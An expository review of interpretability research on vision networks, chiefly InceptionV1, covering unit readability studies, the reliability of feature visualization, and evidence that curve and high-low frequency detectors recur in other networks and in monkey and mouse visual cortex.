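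To measure this effect, they replaced the strongly activating reference images with ones from the middle of the unit's range, which give almost no information about what it detects. Accuracy should have dropped to 50%, but it was 60.0% for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32. In the 2023 study, the two networks had scored 83% and 80%, which is 23 and about 26 points above these baselines, so subtracting the baselines reverses their order.

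The reversal depends on the method of correction. ResNet-50 could have improved on its baseline by at most 40 points, and ViT-B/32 by at most 46.4. They achieved 57.5% and 56.9% of that possible improvement, which is practically a tie. With either correction, the three-point gap in the original scores is not evidence of a difference in readability.

InceptionV1's baseline is unknown. In the 2020 experiment, people who saw no reference images performed close to chance, but they also lacked the weakly activating images that make elimination possible. The automated score also compares photographs with weakly activating reference images, so it probably has the same flaw. InceptionV1's first place among 835 networks could partly reflect how easy its weakly activating images are to recognize.

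Colin and colleagues designed two replacement tests. In one, people see what activates a feature and then click where they think it occurs in a new image. In the other, they describe the feature in words. Both tests use features found by sparse autoencoders instead of single units, because superposition can make single units misleading. The earlier comparisons had assumed that a network's features line up with its units.

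One study tested how well 377 people could read six vision transformers. In the clicking test, where chance is 50, scores ranged from 71 for DINOv2, a network trained without labels, to 86 for a transformer trained on labelled images. Accuracy on other tasks did not predict how readable a network was, but features active in small, well-defined areas tended to be easier to read. The study did not test InceptionV1 or any other convolutional network.

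Their participants were most confident when describing DINOv2's features, yet DINOv2 came last in the clicking test, and participants also agreed least about what its features were. The 2018 claim rested on the impressions of a few researchers who knew InceptionV1 well, and such impressions can be wrong about which network is easier to read.

### An experiment that would settle it

InceptionV1's single units are probably somewhat easier to read than those of most networks, but they are unlikely to be exceptional. If so, choosing the network for its readability introduced a bias, though probably a small one for single units. The remaining uncertainty comes mostly from how readability was tested, and researchers could remove much of it with a better-designed comparison.

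Such a study would compare InceptionV1 with networks of similar accuracy, such as VGG-16 and the smaller ResNets, all trained on ImageNet. It would sample units from matching kinds of layer and measure each network's baseline as Colin and colleagues did. It would also include images that activate a unit only moderately, since the existing human results for InceptionV1 all come from images at the extremes of activation. To detect a 3-point difference reliably, it would need about 400 units per network, assuming a standard deviation of 15 points, as in the 2023 pilot.

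The study should also retrain every network several times from different random weights. Almost everything known about InceptionV1's readability comes from already trained copies, so nobody can tell whether it is due to the design or to a lucky training run. If all the retrained copies are easier to read than the other networks, the design is responsible, and it would be worth finding out which part of it matters. If only the copy researchers already use is easier to read, the cause is chance in its training.

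InceptionV1's single units might be easier to read than those of other networks, while its sparse autoencoder features are not. In that case, its contents would be no simpler than those of other networks, only arranged in a way that makes single units easier to read. Running the same comparison on sparse autoencoder features would test this.

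## Whether feature visualization works on other networks and can be trusted on this one

Much of what researchers believe about InceptionV1 began with pictures made by feature visualization. If the method makes clear pictures only on this network, researchers can't use it to check whether other networks contain similar units. If its pictures are misleading even on InceptionV1, some early descriptions of its units may be wrong.

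### Settings chosen for one network

Before they could compare nine networks, Zimmermann and colleagues had to replace two settings tuned on InceptionV1: the number of optimization steps and the weight on a diversity term, which makes several pictures of the same unit differ from one another. If $a_i$ is the activation of channel $i$ when the network processes picture $m$, *Feature Visualization* defines the term as

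$$G^{(m)}_{ij}=\sum_{x,y}a_i(x,y)\,a_j(x,y),\qquad C=-\sum_{m\neq n}\frac{G^{(m)}\cdot G^{(n)}}{\lVert G^{(m)}\rVert\,\lVert G^{(n)}\rVert}$$

Each entry of $G$ measures how strongly two channels are active in the same places, so $G$ records a picture's textures but not their positions. $C$ is high when the pictures have little texture in common. The computer maximizes the unit's activation plus $w\,C$. If the weight $w$ is too small, the pictures look alike, and if it is too large, they fill up with details unrelated to the unit, such as stray eyes.

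The best values sometimes differed between two units in the same layer, so Zimmermann and colleagues replaced the fixed values with rules applied to each unit separately. Optimization ran for at least 2,500 steps and stopped when the gradients were no longer shrinking. To set $w$, they first found the real photograph that activated the unit most. They then raised $w$ tenfold at a time until the pictures activated the unit less than that photograph did, and used six more trials to narrow down the largest $w$ at which the pictures activated it at least as strongly. One batch of pictures took between 2 and 90 minutes on a graphics processor.

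These rules made the comparison between networks fairer, but Zimmermann and colleagues did not revisit every other choice in the method, and their results suggest that some of those choices still favoured older networks. Participants' scores fell as the network's accuracy rose when they saw synthetic pictures, but had no clear relation to accuracy when they saw real photographs. If the units of newer networks were harder to understand, scores with photographs should have fallen too. It seems more likely that the synthetic pictures were worse, although seven networks are too few to be sure.

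### Style transfer, where InceptionV1 was the difficult case

InceptionV1 had once had a similar problem with style transfer, a technique that redraws one image in the style of another, such as a photograph of a tower in the style of a painting. The technique optimizes an image so that some of its activations match the photograph's at each position, while its textures, measured by the same matrix $G$, match the painting's.

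According to *Differentiable Image Parameterizations* (2018), almost everyone who did style transfer used a version of VGG, because other networks consistently gave poor results. One proposed explanation was that VGG is so large that it keeps information other networks discard. Another was that other networks shrink the spatial grid more aggressively and lose information about where things are. *Differentiable Image Parameterizations* suggested a third, that checkerboard patterns in the gradients of most modern networks make the image hard to optimize.

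The remedy was to describe the image as a sum of waves, from broad and smooth to very fine, using a Fourier transform, and to adjust the waves instead of the pixels. Neighbouring pixels usually have similar values, so changing them one by one is inefficient. Adjusting the waves, combined with small random transformations of the image, made style transfer work on InceptionV1.

InceptionV1's layers held enough information about style all along. The fault was in the optimization, though before that change someone could reasonably have concluded that the layers held too little. The optimization may also be at fault when feature visualization produces a mess on a newer network.

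### Deeper networks

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert had already used the Fourier encoding for feature visualization in 2017, boosting the broad waves to hold back fine detail. In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) investigated why this stops working on large modern networks. They made images for all 1,000 ImageNet categories with a vision transformer, and these images had much more energy in the fine waves than real photographs do. Images made with VGG did not have this problem. More random transformations did not solve it, and Fel and colleagues suspect the boost is too weak for very deep networks.

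Their own method, MACO, removes the computer's freedom to add fine detail. Every wave has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which determines where its crests fall. MACO fixes all the magnitudes at their average over real photographs and optimizes only the phases:

$$x=\mathcal{F}^{-1}\big(r\,e^{i\varphi}\big),\qquad r=\mathbb{E}_{\text{photographs}}\,|\mathcal{F}(x)|$$

where $\mathcal{F}$ is the Fourier transform, $r$ the fixed magnitudes and $\varphi$ the phases. This works because people recognize objects mainly from the phases. An image with the phases of a cat photograph and ordinary magnitudes still looks like a cat.

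Fel and colleagues tested MACO on three newer networks. For each network, they made 500 pictures, each optimized for a different category, and showed them to six other classifiers. The table gives the lowest and highest shares of pictures that these classifiers assigned to the intended category.

| Network used to make the pictures | MACO | 2017 method |
|---|---|---|
| ResNetV2 | 82–97% | 20–64% |
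| FlexiViT (a vision transformer) | 64–96% | 25–61% |
| ViT (a vision transformer) | 48–84% | 25–62% |

Other networks could therefore recognize most of the images MACO produced, so the images were probably not noise that only the original network responded to.

They also tested 174 people on units from the final layers of VGG16, ResNet-50 and a vision transformer. Participants saw two copies of a photograph with different parts covered up and had to decide which copy would activate the unit more. MACO's pictures helped them significantly more than the 2017 method's, which were not significantly better than no pictures. The transformer was the hardest of the three networks to predict.

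Making pictures more realistic can lower how strongly they activate the chosen category. When Fel and colleagues removed the random crops and noise from MACO, the category's score rose from about 5 to nearly 12, but the pictures looked less like real members of the category. As with Lucid's pictures of InceptionV1, someone has to decide how much activation to give up for a picture people can interpret. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that a realistic picture is not necessarily a good explanation. If a network relies on something unnatural, an accurate picture of it may have to look unnatural too.

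An older way to get realistic pictures is to search only among images that a second, generative network can produce. The results can look like photographs, but it is hard to tell which parts come from the network under study and which from the generator. MACO avoids most of this problem because it takes only the average strength of each wave from real photographs.

### Vision transformers

Researchers first have to decide what to visualize in a transformer, because it has no channels produced by sliding filters. Each block of a vision transformer has two main parts. In the attention part, patches of the image exchange information using lists of numbers called keys, queries and values. The feed-forward part then processes each patch separately. *What do Vision Transformers Learn?* (Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues, 2022) mostly studies a transformer whose feed-forward part expands each patch's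 768 numbers to 3,072 and then compresses them back to 768.

Ghiasi and colleagues maximized the sum of one of those numbers over all patches. Pictures for keys, queries and values were mostly meaningless fine-grained patterns, while pictures for the 3,072 expanded numbers were much clearer. They think the network packs too many features into 768 numbers for each number to have a single meaning, and that the larger space lets it keep the features apart. This is the superposition explanation again, and it implies that the success of feature visualization depends on the part of the network being visualized as well as on the network itself.

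One picture from the fifth layer, for example, looked like gravel. The photograph that most activated that feature showed a lizard on a pebbly road, and the feature was active on the pebbles but not on the lizard. Ghiasi and colleagues made pictures for 38 models and reported the same progression from edges and textures to whole objects seen in convolutional networks.

Zimmermann and colleagues nevertheless left transformers out of the part of their study that used synthetic pictures. The standard method gave them nothing coherent. Ghiasi and colleagues' method adds strong random noise to the image throughout most of the optimization, and Zimmermann and colleagues objected that this amounts to a random search for images that happen to activate the feature. Without the noise, the pictures became unintelligible again.

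"Random search" may be too harsh a description, because each of the 400 steps follows a gradient calculated from eight randomly altered copies of the image, and the noise fades to zero by the end. But if a picture makes sense only with one particular kind of noise, the noise may have influenced what it shows. The matching photographs are some reassurance, because nobody optimized them.

### Networks trained to resist attacks

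Feature visualization works most easily on robust networks, such as the attack-resistant ResNet-50 in the nine-network study. For these networks, *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (2019) reports that maximizing a feature produces recognizable pictures, even with no penalty on unnatural images and no later clean-up. The same procedure often gives poor results on ordinary networks. Penalties and clean-up improve those results only somewhat, and may hide features that the network uses.

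This suggests that the noise in ordinary visualizations comes partly from the network, not just the method. An ordinary network responds strongly to faint patterns that people find meaningless, and attackers can exploit that sensitivity. Attack-resistant training reduces the sensitivity, which leaves fewer meaningless patterns for optimization to find. The robust ResNet-50's good results with synthetic pictures fit this account, although real photographs were still more helpful.

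These results are of limited use for judging InceptionV1, whose designers did not train it to resist attacks. Clear pictures from a robust network show what that network learned, and an ordinary network with the same design may have learned different features.

### Newer work

*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) still presents MACO as the modern form of feature visualization and the main successor to the 2017 method. It attributes the older method's limited adoption to the many tricks needed to make its images interpretable and the difficulty of applying it to deeper networks.

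Other researchers have interpreted features without synthetic images. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) had people interpret features from every layer of three vision transformers using the real images that activated each feature most, together with the most active patches and categories. The paper describes showing only the most activating image as common practice in vision research, and reports that the extra information made features considerably easier to interpret.

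So the method does transfer, but usually only after researchers have adapted it to the new network.

### How photographs and visualizations pass through InceptionV1

An image optimized to activate a unit does activate it, but it might do so through pathways in the earlier layers that photographs never activate. If so, the image would be a poor guide to how the network processes photographs.

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, tested this on InceptionV1. They used units in the final layer because each is meant to detect one known ImageNet category. They then compared how the earlier layers responded to a visualization of a category and to photographs of it. They measured similarity with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if a layer's activations have the same order from weakest to strongest for both images, and 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

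A raw correlation is hard to interpret on its own, so they placed it between two reference points for each layer. If $s_{\text{same}}$ is the average similarity between photographs of the same category, $s_{\text{diff}}$ that between photographs of different categories, and $s_{\text{vis}}$ that between visualizations and photographs of the same category, the score is

$$\frac{s_{\text{vis}}-s_{\text{diff}}}{s_{\text{same}}-s_{\text{diff}}}$$

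A score of 1 means that, at that layer, a visualization of a goldfish is as similar to goldfish photographs as they are to one another. A score of 0 means that it is no more similar to them than photographs of pizzas or aeroplanes are. In a made-up example, if goldfish photographs had a similarity of 0.40 to one another and 0.30 to photographs of other things, and the visualization had a similarity of 0.31 to goldfish photographs, the score would be (0.31 − 0.30) / (0.40 − 0.30), or 0.1.

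The score was close to 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the network, which includes all of early vision, and rose only in the last third. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that these visualizations do not explain how the network processes photographs. They say that visualizations may reasonably differ from photographs in fine detail, but that the two should have agreed in the middle layers, where units respond to parts of objects.

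Comparing every photograph with every other would have taken about 1,800 years of computing, so the test covered ten randomly chosen categories with ten visualizations each. The sample is small, but two other measures of similarity gave the same result.

The network might process visualizations unusually just because they look strange. To check this, Geirhos and colleagues repeated the analysis with photographs of things outside the 1,000 ImageNet categories. In all but the last few layers, the network still processed two such photographs of the same kind of thing more similarly than a visualization and a photograph of its category. Ordinary unfamiliarity therefore can't explain the result, although optimized images may be much stranger than any photograph.

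The test is harder to interpret in the early layers. It compares activations position by position, and the first convolution alone has 802,816 activations. Two photographs of goldfish can have very different activations there just because one fish is on the left and the other on the right. Optimized pictures are at a further disadvantage because they often repeat a pattern all over the image. The denominator of the score is also a problem, since it measures how much more alike photographs of the same category are than photographs of different categories. If this gap is only 0.02, a change of 0.01 in the similarity moves the score by half the scale. Geirhos and colleagues excluded the few layers with a gap below 0.01, but the low scores in the early layers still deserve less weight than the scores in the middle of the network.

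A visualization can score high and still be misleading. If all the cows in a dataset stand on grass and a unit responds only to the grass, a visualization of a cow on grass would score high even though the unit does not respond to the cow.

Geirhos and colleagues also showed that someone with access to a network can change its visualizations almost completely while hardly affecting how it classifies photographs. Nobody suspects that InceptionV1 was altered this way, but the finding is a reason not to rely on visualizations alone when checking a network supplied by someone else.

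### What the strongest input leaves open

In the same paper, Geirhos and colleagues proved that, in general, you can infer little about a function's other values from knowing where it reaches its highest and lowest values. This is a more basic limitation of looking only at the input that activates a unit most.

A simple case shows why. Let $x$ run from 0 to 1 and measure how closely an image resembles a perfect curve, and consider two possible units:

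$$f_1(x)=\max(0,\,2x-1),\qquad f_2(x)=\min(1,\,2x)$$

Both have an activation of 0 at $x=0$ and 1 at $x=1$, so the same two pictures would illustrate either unit. At $x=\tfrac12$, however, $f_1$ is 0 and $f_2$ is 1, so a rough curve that fully activates the second unit doesn't activate the first at all. Anyone who knows only the extremes has to make the same guess for both units, and that guess will be wrong by at least half the range for one of them.

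The theorem shows that no way of reading the pictures can guarantee a better result than always guessing the midpoint. This holds even if we know that the function is a neural network, or that it never decreases as its inputs increase. For these functions, the extremes can't even guarantee a correct answer about whether a new image will activate the unit nearer to its maximum or its minimum. Stronger knowledge about the function can help. For example, the extremes fully determine a straight-line function of a single variable, and they provide some information about a function known to change slowly.

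This result concerns the worst case. Trained units might usually behave more regularly, and the people who predicted the behavior of InceptionV1's units better than chance must have benefited from some such regularity. Geirhos and colleagues accept this, but point out that their counterexamples are simple functions a network could easily learn. How often training produces such functions is an open question.

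They also tested whether simpler units are easier to understand, using 84 InceptionV1 units that people had already been tested on. Units whose optimization direction changed less over the first few steps were somewhat easier for people to predict (the correlation between change in direction and people's scores was −0.36). A second measure of simplicity, based on the whole optimization path, had no relation to people's scores, so the evidence is only preliminary.

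The theorem also applies to dataset examples if researchers look only at the photographs that activate a unit most. Those photographs are real and pass the layer test automatically, but they all come from the top of the unit's activation range. Researchers can distinguish $f_1$ from $f_2$ only by using images that activate the unit to different degrees, so the 800 photographs sorted for curve unit 379 are more informative than any gallery of top images.

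### How much of the InceptionV1 work is at risk

Olah and his colleagues did not claim that the pictures were enough on their own. In the Circuits articles, the pictures served mainly as memorable names for units, which can be useful without describing the units completely. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* makes a similar point about the units themselves, that thinking of them as detectors is helpful even if they are imperfect ones. Its case for trusting InceptionV1's units also rested on photographs that activated them to different degrees and on sets of deliberately varied pictures.

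In practice, Geirhos and colleagues similarly recommend that researchers use visualizations to form hypotheses but not to confirm them, and always combine them with other evidence.

That defence is convincing for the curve detectors, because six of the seven lines of evidence for them do not depend on feature visualization. It is weaker for the interfaces of 2018, which used a picture of each unit to explain why the network had chosen a label. Such an explanation is misleading if the picture is, and *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* acknowledges that the interfaces assume the picture shows what the unit means across different images.

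The catalogue of early vision is in between, since the team looked at some of its units only briefly. A label such as "small circles" may correctly describe what activates a unit most but be a poor guide to what the unit contributes on an ordinary photograph.

The layer test doesn't show that pictures of early units are wrong. It traced pictures of final-layer units through the early layers, whereas most pictures in *Feature Visualization* and the Circuits articles show channels inside the network. A picture of a curve detector in mixed3b can take an unusual route through only five layers, and the curve team read the weights in all of them. For a unit in mixed4e, there are more layers and less independent evidence, so the risk that its picture misleads is probably greater.

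Researchers could settle much of this by repeating the test on units inside the network. For a sample of units from each layer, they would collect photographs that activate the unit strongly, moderately and hardly at all. To remove the problem of position, they would align each photograph and visualization on the spot where the unit is most active. They could then multiply the activations in the previous layer by their weights to see which earlier units were responsible. If the same line and early curve detectors activate a mixed3b unit in both its visualization and its photographs, the visualization is a fair guide to how the unit works. If not, researchers would need to check the catalogue's label for that unit by other means. Running the same test on ResNet-50, with both the 2017 method and MACO, would show whether the mismatch that Geirhos and colleagues found is peculiar to InceptionV1.

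## Which early visual features recur in other networks and in animals

A careful description of a unit in InceptionV1 is more useful if other vision systems contain the same kind of unit. In 2020, Olah and colleagues suspected that many do, but had only a few examples. The evidence has since grown, and some of it comes from the brains of monkeys and mice.

### What counts as the same feature

Some made-up numbers for Olah and colleagues' example of fur and dog-body detectors show how badly correlation can mislead. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 photographs show dogs and another 20 show other furry animals. A unit for dog bodies is active on the 100, and a unit for fur on all 120. If each unit is simply on or off, their correlation is

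$$\frac{0.10-0.10\times0.12}{\sqrt{0.10\times0.90\times0.12\times0.88}}\approx0.90$$

That is a very high correlation for two units that detect different things. The difference shows only in the 20 photographs of other animals, and it would almost disappear in a dataset with few such photographs.

Other kinds of evidence have weaknesses of their own:

| Evidence | What researchers compare | How it can mislead |
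|---|---|---|
| Likeness by eye | Feature visualizations and dataset examples | The pictures show only the strongest responses, and people see resemblances easily |
| Correlated responses | Activations on the same images | Different features often occur together |
| Matching tuning | Responses to drawn images that vary in a known way, such as by angle | The drawings may leave out whatever distinguishes the two features |
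| Matching construction | Weights from features in earlier layers | Researchers first have to match the earlier features |

Networks are least likely to match by chance in how they build a feature, so Olah and colleagues wanted to see the same weights between the same features in several networks. Few features have come close to meeting that standard.

### Edges and colour contrasts

The first layer is the easiest to compare across networks because its weights connect directly to the pixels, so each filter can be viewed as a small image. If two networks have the same first-layer filter, they compute the same feature in the same way.

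In nearly every convolutional network trained on photographs, the first layer consists mostly of Gabor filters, which detect edges, and filters that detect colour contrast. InceptionV1 has both, though its filters are untidier than most. Pospisil, Pasupathy and Bair (2018) point out in *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network* that many of AlexNet's 96 first-layer filters respond to a limited range of angles and stripe widths, like neurons in animals' V1, the first visual area of the cortex.

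Researchers widely agree that these early features recur, but they disagree about later layers. Li and colleagues found that far fewer units in the later layers of an AlexNet had a close match in a separately trained AlexNet.

### Curve detectors in other networks

Olah and colleagues published pictures of curve detectors from AlexNet, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50 beside those from InceptionV1. They reported finding them in every non-trivial vision model they had examined carefully. They also reported seeing the same few low-level features in networks trained on Places, a dataset of scene photographs, and in plain convolutional networks trained from scratch.

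The evidence that curve detectors recur in other networks is mostly visual resemblance. However, the comb-like lines in the visualizations of InceptionV1's curve detectors also appear in visualizations from many other networks, including some trained on the Places dataset. Nobody predicted these lines, so wishful thinking is a less likely explanation for them than for the similar curves. The lines could still come from the visualization method, which was the same for all the networks.

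Pospisil and colleagues tested tuning directly, treating AlexNet as a physiologist would treat an animal. They showed it 51 simple shapes at up to eight rotations, 362 images in all, which an earlier study had shown to macaque monkeys while recording from V4, a middle stage of the visual cortex. Many V4 neurons respond to a certain curvature at a certain position around an object's edge, such as a sharp point at the upper left. If $\kappa$ is the curvature at a point on the outline and $\theta$ its angle from the centre of the shape, the standard description of such a neuron is

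$$r(\kappa,\theta)\propto\exp\!\Big(-\frac{(\kappa-\mu_c)^2}{2\sigma_c^2}\Big)\exp\!\Big(-\frac{(\theta-\mu_a)^2}{2\sigma_a^2}\Big)$$

where $\mu_c$ and $\mu_a$ are the preferred curvature and angle, and $\sigma_c$ and $\sigma_a$ measure how much each can vary.

Many AlexNet units fitted this description about as well as good examples of V4 neurons did. In an untrained copy of AlexNet, only about 14% of units had a correlation above 0.5 with the description, and none fitted it as well as the best units in the trained network. Training therefore improves the fit, although AlexNet was not trained to find outlines.

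A unit that detects lines can fit the curvature description well when tested on drawn shapes. Unit 113 in AlexNet's second layer had a correlation of 0.78 with the description and seemed to respond most to shapes with a sharp point at the upper left. In photographs, however, it responded to lines at one angle, whether or not they belonged to the edge of an object. When the researchers moved the drawn shapes 13 pixels to the left, the unit still responded at 87% of its maximum strength, but its pattern of responses across the shapes was almost unrelated to the earlier one.

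In AlexNet's third to fifth layers, the units that best fit the curvature model were more often actually tuned to curvature. One responded to the broad lower edges of light objects, especially dogs' paws. Only units in the deepest four layers kept their preferences as consistently as V4 neurons when the shapes moved. AlexNet therefore has units tuned to curvature, but those most like V4 neurons are much deeper in the network than InceptionV1's curve detectors. Their responses also depend on where a curve lies on an object, whereas an InceptionV1 curve detector responds to any suitable curve, so the two may not be the same feature.

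### Curves in the monkey brain

Pospisil and colleagues also matched AlexNet's units with 109 individual V4 neurons. The best AlexNet unit predicted responses better than the curvature description for 53 of the neurons, and the description did better for the other 56. Most of these differences were not significant. AlexNet was trained only to name objects, but its best units predicted V4 neurons about as well as a formula that scientists had designed for the purpose.

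Tang, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Curvature-processing domains in primate V4*, found an arrangement in macaques that resembles InceptionV1's family of curve detectors. They measured changes in light reflected from the cortex of six anaesthetized monkeys, which indicate where the cortex is active. They found patches in V4 that responded more to circles than to triangles, but found none in the earlier areas V1 and V2. The patches were about half a millimetre across and covered about 12% of the visible V4 surface.

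They then used a microscope to record 1,923 individual neurons, showing each one 19 kinds of line and shape at various rotations.

| Neurons that prefer | Inside the patches (788 neurons) | Outside (1,135 neurons) |
|---|---|---|
| Circles | 25.6% | 7.3% |
| Curves at a certain angle | 19.2% | 11.7% |
| Both | 14.4% | 1.8% |
| Neither, by these tests | 40.9% | 79.2% |

The neurons tuned to curve angle preferred various directions around the full circle, and those with similar preferences tended to be close together. This is the closest parallel to InceptionV1's family of curve detectors. But the neurons were less specialized than the word "detector" suggests. On average, neurons in the patches responded to triangles about half as strongly as to their preferred curved shapes, and neighbours could differ greatly in which other shapes activated them.

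Other researchers have found the same kind of organization. *Curvature domains in V4 of macaque monkey* reports patches that responded more strongly to curved lines and stripes than to straight ones. *Clustered functional domains for curves and corners in cortical area V4* reports that neurons selective for curves and neurons selective for corners formed separate clusters in awake monkeys, so the finding doesn't depend on anaesthesia.

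Curve-selective neurons are well established in monkeys, and neuroscientists knew about them long before anyone studied InceptionV1. The parallel shows that a network and a brain can develop similar features, but not that studying a network can teach us something new about brains.

### A feature nobody expected

The fifteen high-low frequency detectors in mixed3a are a better test because researchers first noticed them in a network. Their name refers to spatial frequency, or how quickly brightness changes across an image. Fur and gravel have high frequencies, while clear sky and blurred backgrounds have low ones.

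The photographs that activate these units most include a microphone's metal lattice and a hummingbird's tiny head feathers, both against blurred backgrounds. They also include the brushed metal of a music player next to its shiny screen, and the lettering of a watermark. The units therefore detect the change in texture itself, which usually, but not always, coincides with the edge of an object.

To test this, *High-Low Frequency Detectors* used drawn images with a fine pattern on one side and a coarse one on the other. The researchers rotated the images and varied the difference in frequency between the two patterns. Each unit responded to a limited range of angles, and together the units covered all 360 degrees.

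A network could build such a unit from earlier units that already have a fine side and a smooth side. It could also take detectors for fine texture and for smooth texture, neither of which has a direction, and place them on opposite sides. To find out which, the researchers examined the weights from conv2d2, the layer before. They used matrix factorization, which approximates a large table of numbers by combining a few simple patterns. If $W_{ij}(u,v)$ is the weight from unit $i$ in conv2d2 to detector $j$ at position $(u,v)$, the approximation is

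$$W_{ij}(u,v)\approx h_i\,S^{A}_j(u,v)+l_i\,S^{B}_j(u,v),\qquad h_i,\,l_i\ge0$$

The numbers $h_i$ and $l_i$ measure how much unit $i$ belongs to each of two groups, and they are the same for every detector. The grids $S^A_j$ and $S^B_j$ show where activity in each group excites or inhibits detector $j$. For six detectors, this replaces 6 × 192 × 9 = 10,368 weights with 2 × 192 + 6 × 2 × 9 = 492 numbers.

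Feature visualization of the two groups from the factorization showed generic fine texture for one and smooth texture for the other. The researchers confirmed this with drawn patterns of a single frequency. One group responded to high frequencies and the other to low ones, and the pattern's angle had little effect on either. In the grids, each detector responded most when the high-frequency group was active only on one side and the low-frequency group only on the other.

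A simplified detector shows why this works. Let $H$ and $L$ be the activity of the high- and low-frequency groups on the left or right:

$$z=(H_{\text{left}}-H_{\text{right}})+(L_{\text{right}}-L_{\text{left}})$$

If each group has an activity of 1 where its texture is present and 0 elsewhere, an image with fine texture on the left and smooth texture on the right gives $z=2$. An image with the same texture everywhere, whether fine or smooth, gives 0. The reverse arrangement gives −2, which the ReLU turns into zero, so the unit responds only when the fine texture is on the left and the smooth texture is on the right.

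The real weights are less tidy. For example, the weights from unit 181 in conv2d2 to one of the detectors suggest that the unit contributes mainly as another detector of fine texture, even though it already responds to a contrast between two textures that the network could use directly.

Of the 20 units in mixed3b with the largest weights from the high-low frequency detectors, eight help to detect boundaries. They usually respond regardless of which side has the higher frequency. Unit 345, for instance, responds to a change in frequency across a vertical line in either direction. Some later units also have strong negative weights from these detectors, so they respond more to regions where a single object continues without a break.

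### High-low frequency detectors in other networks

*High-Low Frequency Detectors* also found these units in three other networks, all at a similar relative depth (a layer's position divided by the total number of layers). It then repeated the factorization in several networks.

| Network | Layer | Depth | Same two groups in the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| InceptionV1 | mixed3a | 33% | yes |
| AlexNet | Conv2D_2 | 29% | yes |
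| ResNetV2-50 | B2_U1_conv2 | 29% | yes |
| InceptionV4 | Mixed_5a | 33% | not reported |
| InceptionV3 | Conv2d_4a | not reported | yes |

Each detector in these networks is a single unit, not a combination of units that researchers assembled. The detectors' preferred angles vary slightly between networks, but each network's family covers the full circle. Olah and colleagues had also shown examples from VGG19, and *High-Low Frequency Detectors* reports three candidates in a version of AlexNet trained on Places.

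The factorization results matter most because they concern how the features are built. InceptionV1's clean split into two groups also appears in networks without the narrow 1×1 step that precedes its 3×3 filters. The split is therefore unlikely to be a by-product of that step, even though the step's structure is much like the factorization.

This is the best evidence that any feature beyond the first layer recurs in convolutional networks, but it falls short of what Olah and colleagues asked for because it compares the weights of one step rather than several. InceptionV3 and InceptionV4 are descendants of InceptionV1, so AlexNet and ResNetV2-50 are the more independent cases. The agreement in depth is less precise than it looks, because AlexNet has only eight layers and a shift of one layer would change its depth figure by more than 12 percentage points.

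### A possible match in mice

Olah and colleagues wrote that it would be "extremely strong evidence" for universality if networks could predict a feature unknown to neuroscience and biologists then found it in animals. Some neuroscientists had told them that high-low frequency detectors might be a candidate. Six years later, *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* (Ding, Tran and colleagues, 2026) described neurons that resemble these detectors.

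Researchers wanted to know how much an image can change without reducing a neuron's response. On the first day, they showed awake mice 5,100 photographs from ImageNet while recording thousands of neurons in V1. Overnight, they trained convolutional networks to predict each neuron's responses. Across 33,714 neurons from 14 mice, the median correlation between predicted and actual responses was 0.71, after allowing for noise in the recordings.

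They then used this model to design images for individual neurons. For each neuron, they found the image predicted to activate it most, then made 20 more that differed from one another as much as possible while keeping the predicted response at 85% of that maximum or higher. The next day, they showed the images to the same mice. In tests on 500 neurons, the varied images produced on average 75% of the response to the best image, so the model's predictions largely held in living animals.

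For many neurons, one part of the image stayed the same across the whole set, while the other part looked like different pieces of the same texture. To test this division, Ding and colleagues built new images that combined a fixed part with random pieces of a texture. In the mice, these images produced 86% as much response as the original varied images. Images made of texture alone produced 31%, so a strong response depended on the fixed part.

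In a random sample of 1,200 neurons, about 77% preferred higher frequencies in the variable part than in the fixed part, while about 5% preferred lower frequencies there.

To see whether such neurons might help detect objects, the team used photographs of birds with hand-drawn outlines and replaced each bird and its background with striped patterns. The model predicted that 99.1% of the neurons would respond most to an image patch containing a boundary. The stripes on the two sides of the preferred boundary differed only in frequency for 39.2% of the neurons, only in angle for 21.6%, and in both for 38.3%. By contrast, most simulated neurons of the two classic V1 types preferred a single uniform pattern. The team ran this test only in the model, so the results are predictions about mice.

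Ding and colleagues write that their finding "closely parallels" high-low frequency detectors. The similarity is real, but there are differences:

- An InceptionV1 detector accepts smooth texture in general on its low-frequency side, while a mouse neuron wants a particular pattern there. Replacing that pattern with random pieces of photographs reduced the response to 55%.
- The high-frequency side is also more particular in mice, since using a texture designed for another neuron reduced the response to 74%.
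- In InceptionV1, the detectors are a small family, 15 of the 256 units in mixed3a. In mice, the preference for different frequencies on the two sides is spread over most of the neurons tested.

No one has yet tested whether the mouse combines a group of high-frequency neurons with a group of low-frequency ones, as InceptionV1 does. Ding and colleagues analysed 706 connected pairs of neurons in one mouse's visual cortex and found that neurons receiving a connection tended to tolerate more variation in the images they respond to than the neurons sending it. This finding provides little evidence about whether the mouse combines the two groups.

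This evidence is partly a match in tuning, and it is weaker than the confirmed prediction that Olah and colleagues had in mind. Ding and colleagues weren't looking for high-low frequency detectors, so they are less likely to have read the feature into their data. But for the same reason, they didn't run the most direct test, which would be to show mice the drawn images that researchers had used on InceptionV1.

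The match is still interesting because laboratory mice, unlike the network, don't learn to see from photographs. The network could have learned to use the blur that a camera adds behind its subject, but if mice use the same cue, the reason must be more general. Perhaps the surfaces of objects tend to differ in texture from whatever is behind them.

### Searching many networks at once

Studying one feature at a time can't show how much of a network is shared, so some researchers have searched whole networks for matches automatically. In *Rosetta Neurons*, Dravid, Gandelsman and colleagues (2023) compared eight models, including convolutional networks, vision transformers and image generators. They had a generator make 1,600 images, showed these to the other networks, and correlated the activity of every pair of units at each position in the image. They kept a pair only if each unit was among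 the other's five closest matches.

Each comparison typically found around 50 features shared by the models, including colours, shading, outlines and parts of objects. Because the models differed in design and task, this is good evidence that some features recur widely. But the method relies on correlation, which can mislead. For example, two networks had matching units that seemed to detect dogs' tongues, but in one picture the units were active where a tongue would normally be, even though the tongue wasn't visible. They may have been responding to the surroundings of a tongue.

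Outlines are related to curves, but *Rosetta Neurons* doesn't identify a family of curve detectors at different angles or a family of high-low frequency detectors. Their absence means little, since the method wasn't designed to look for families.

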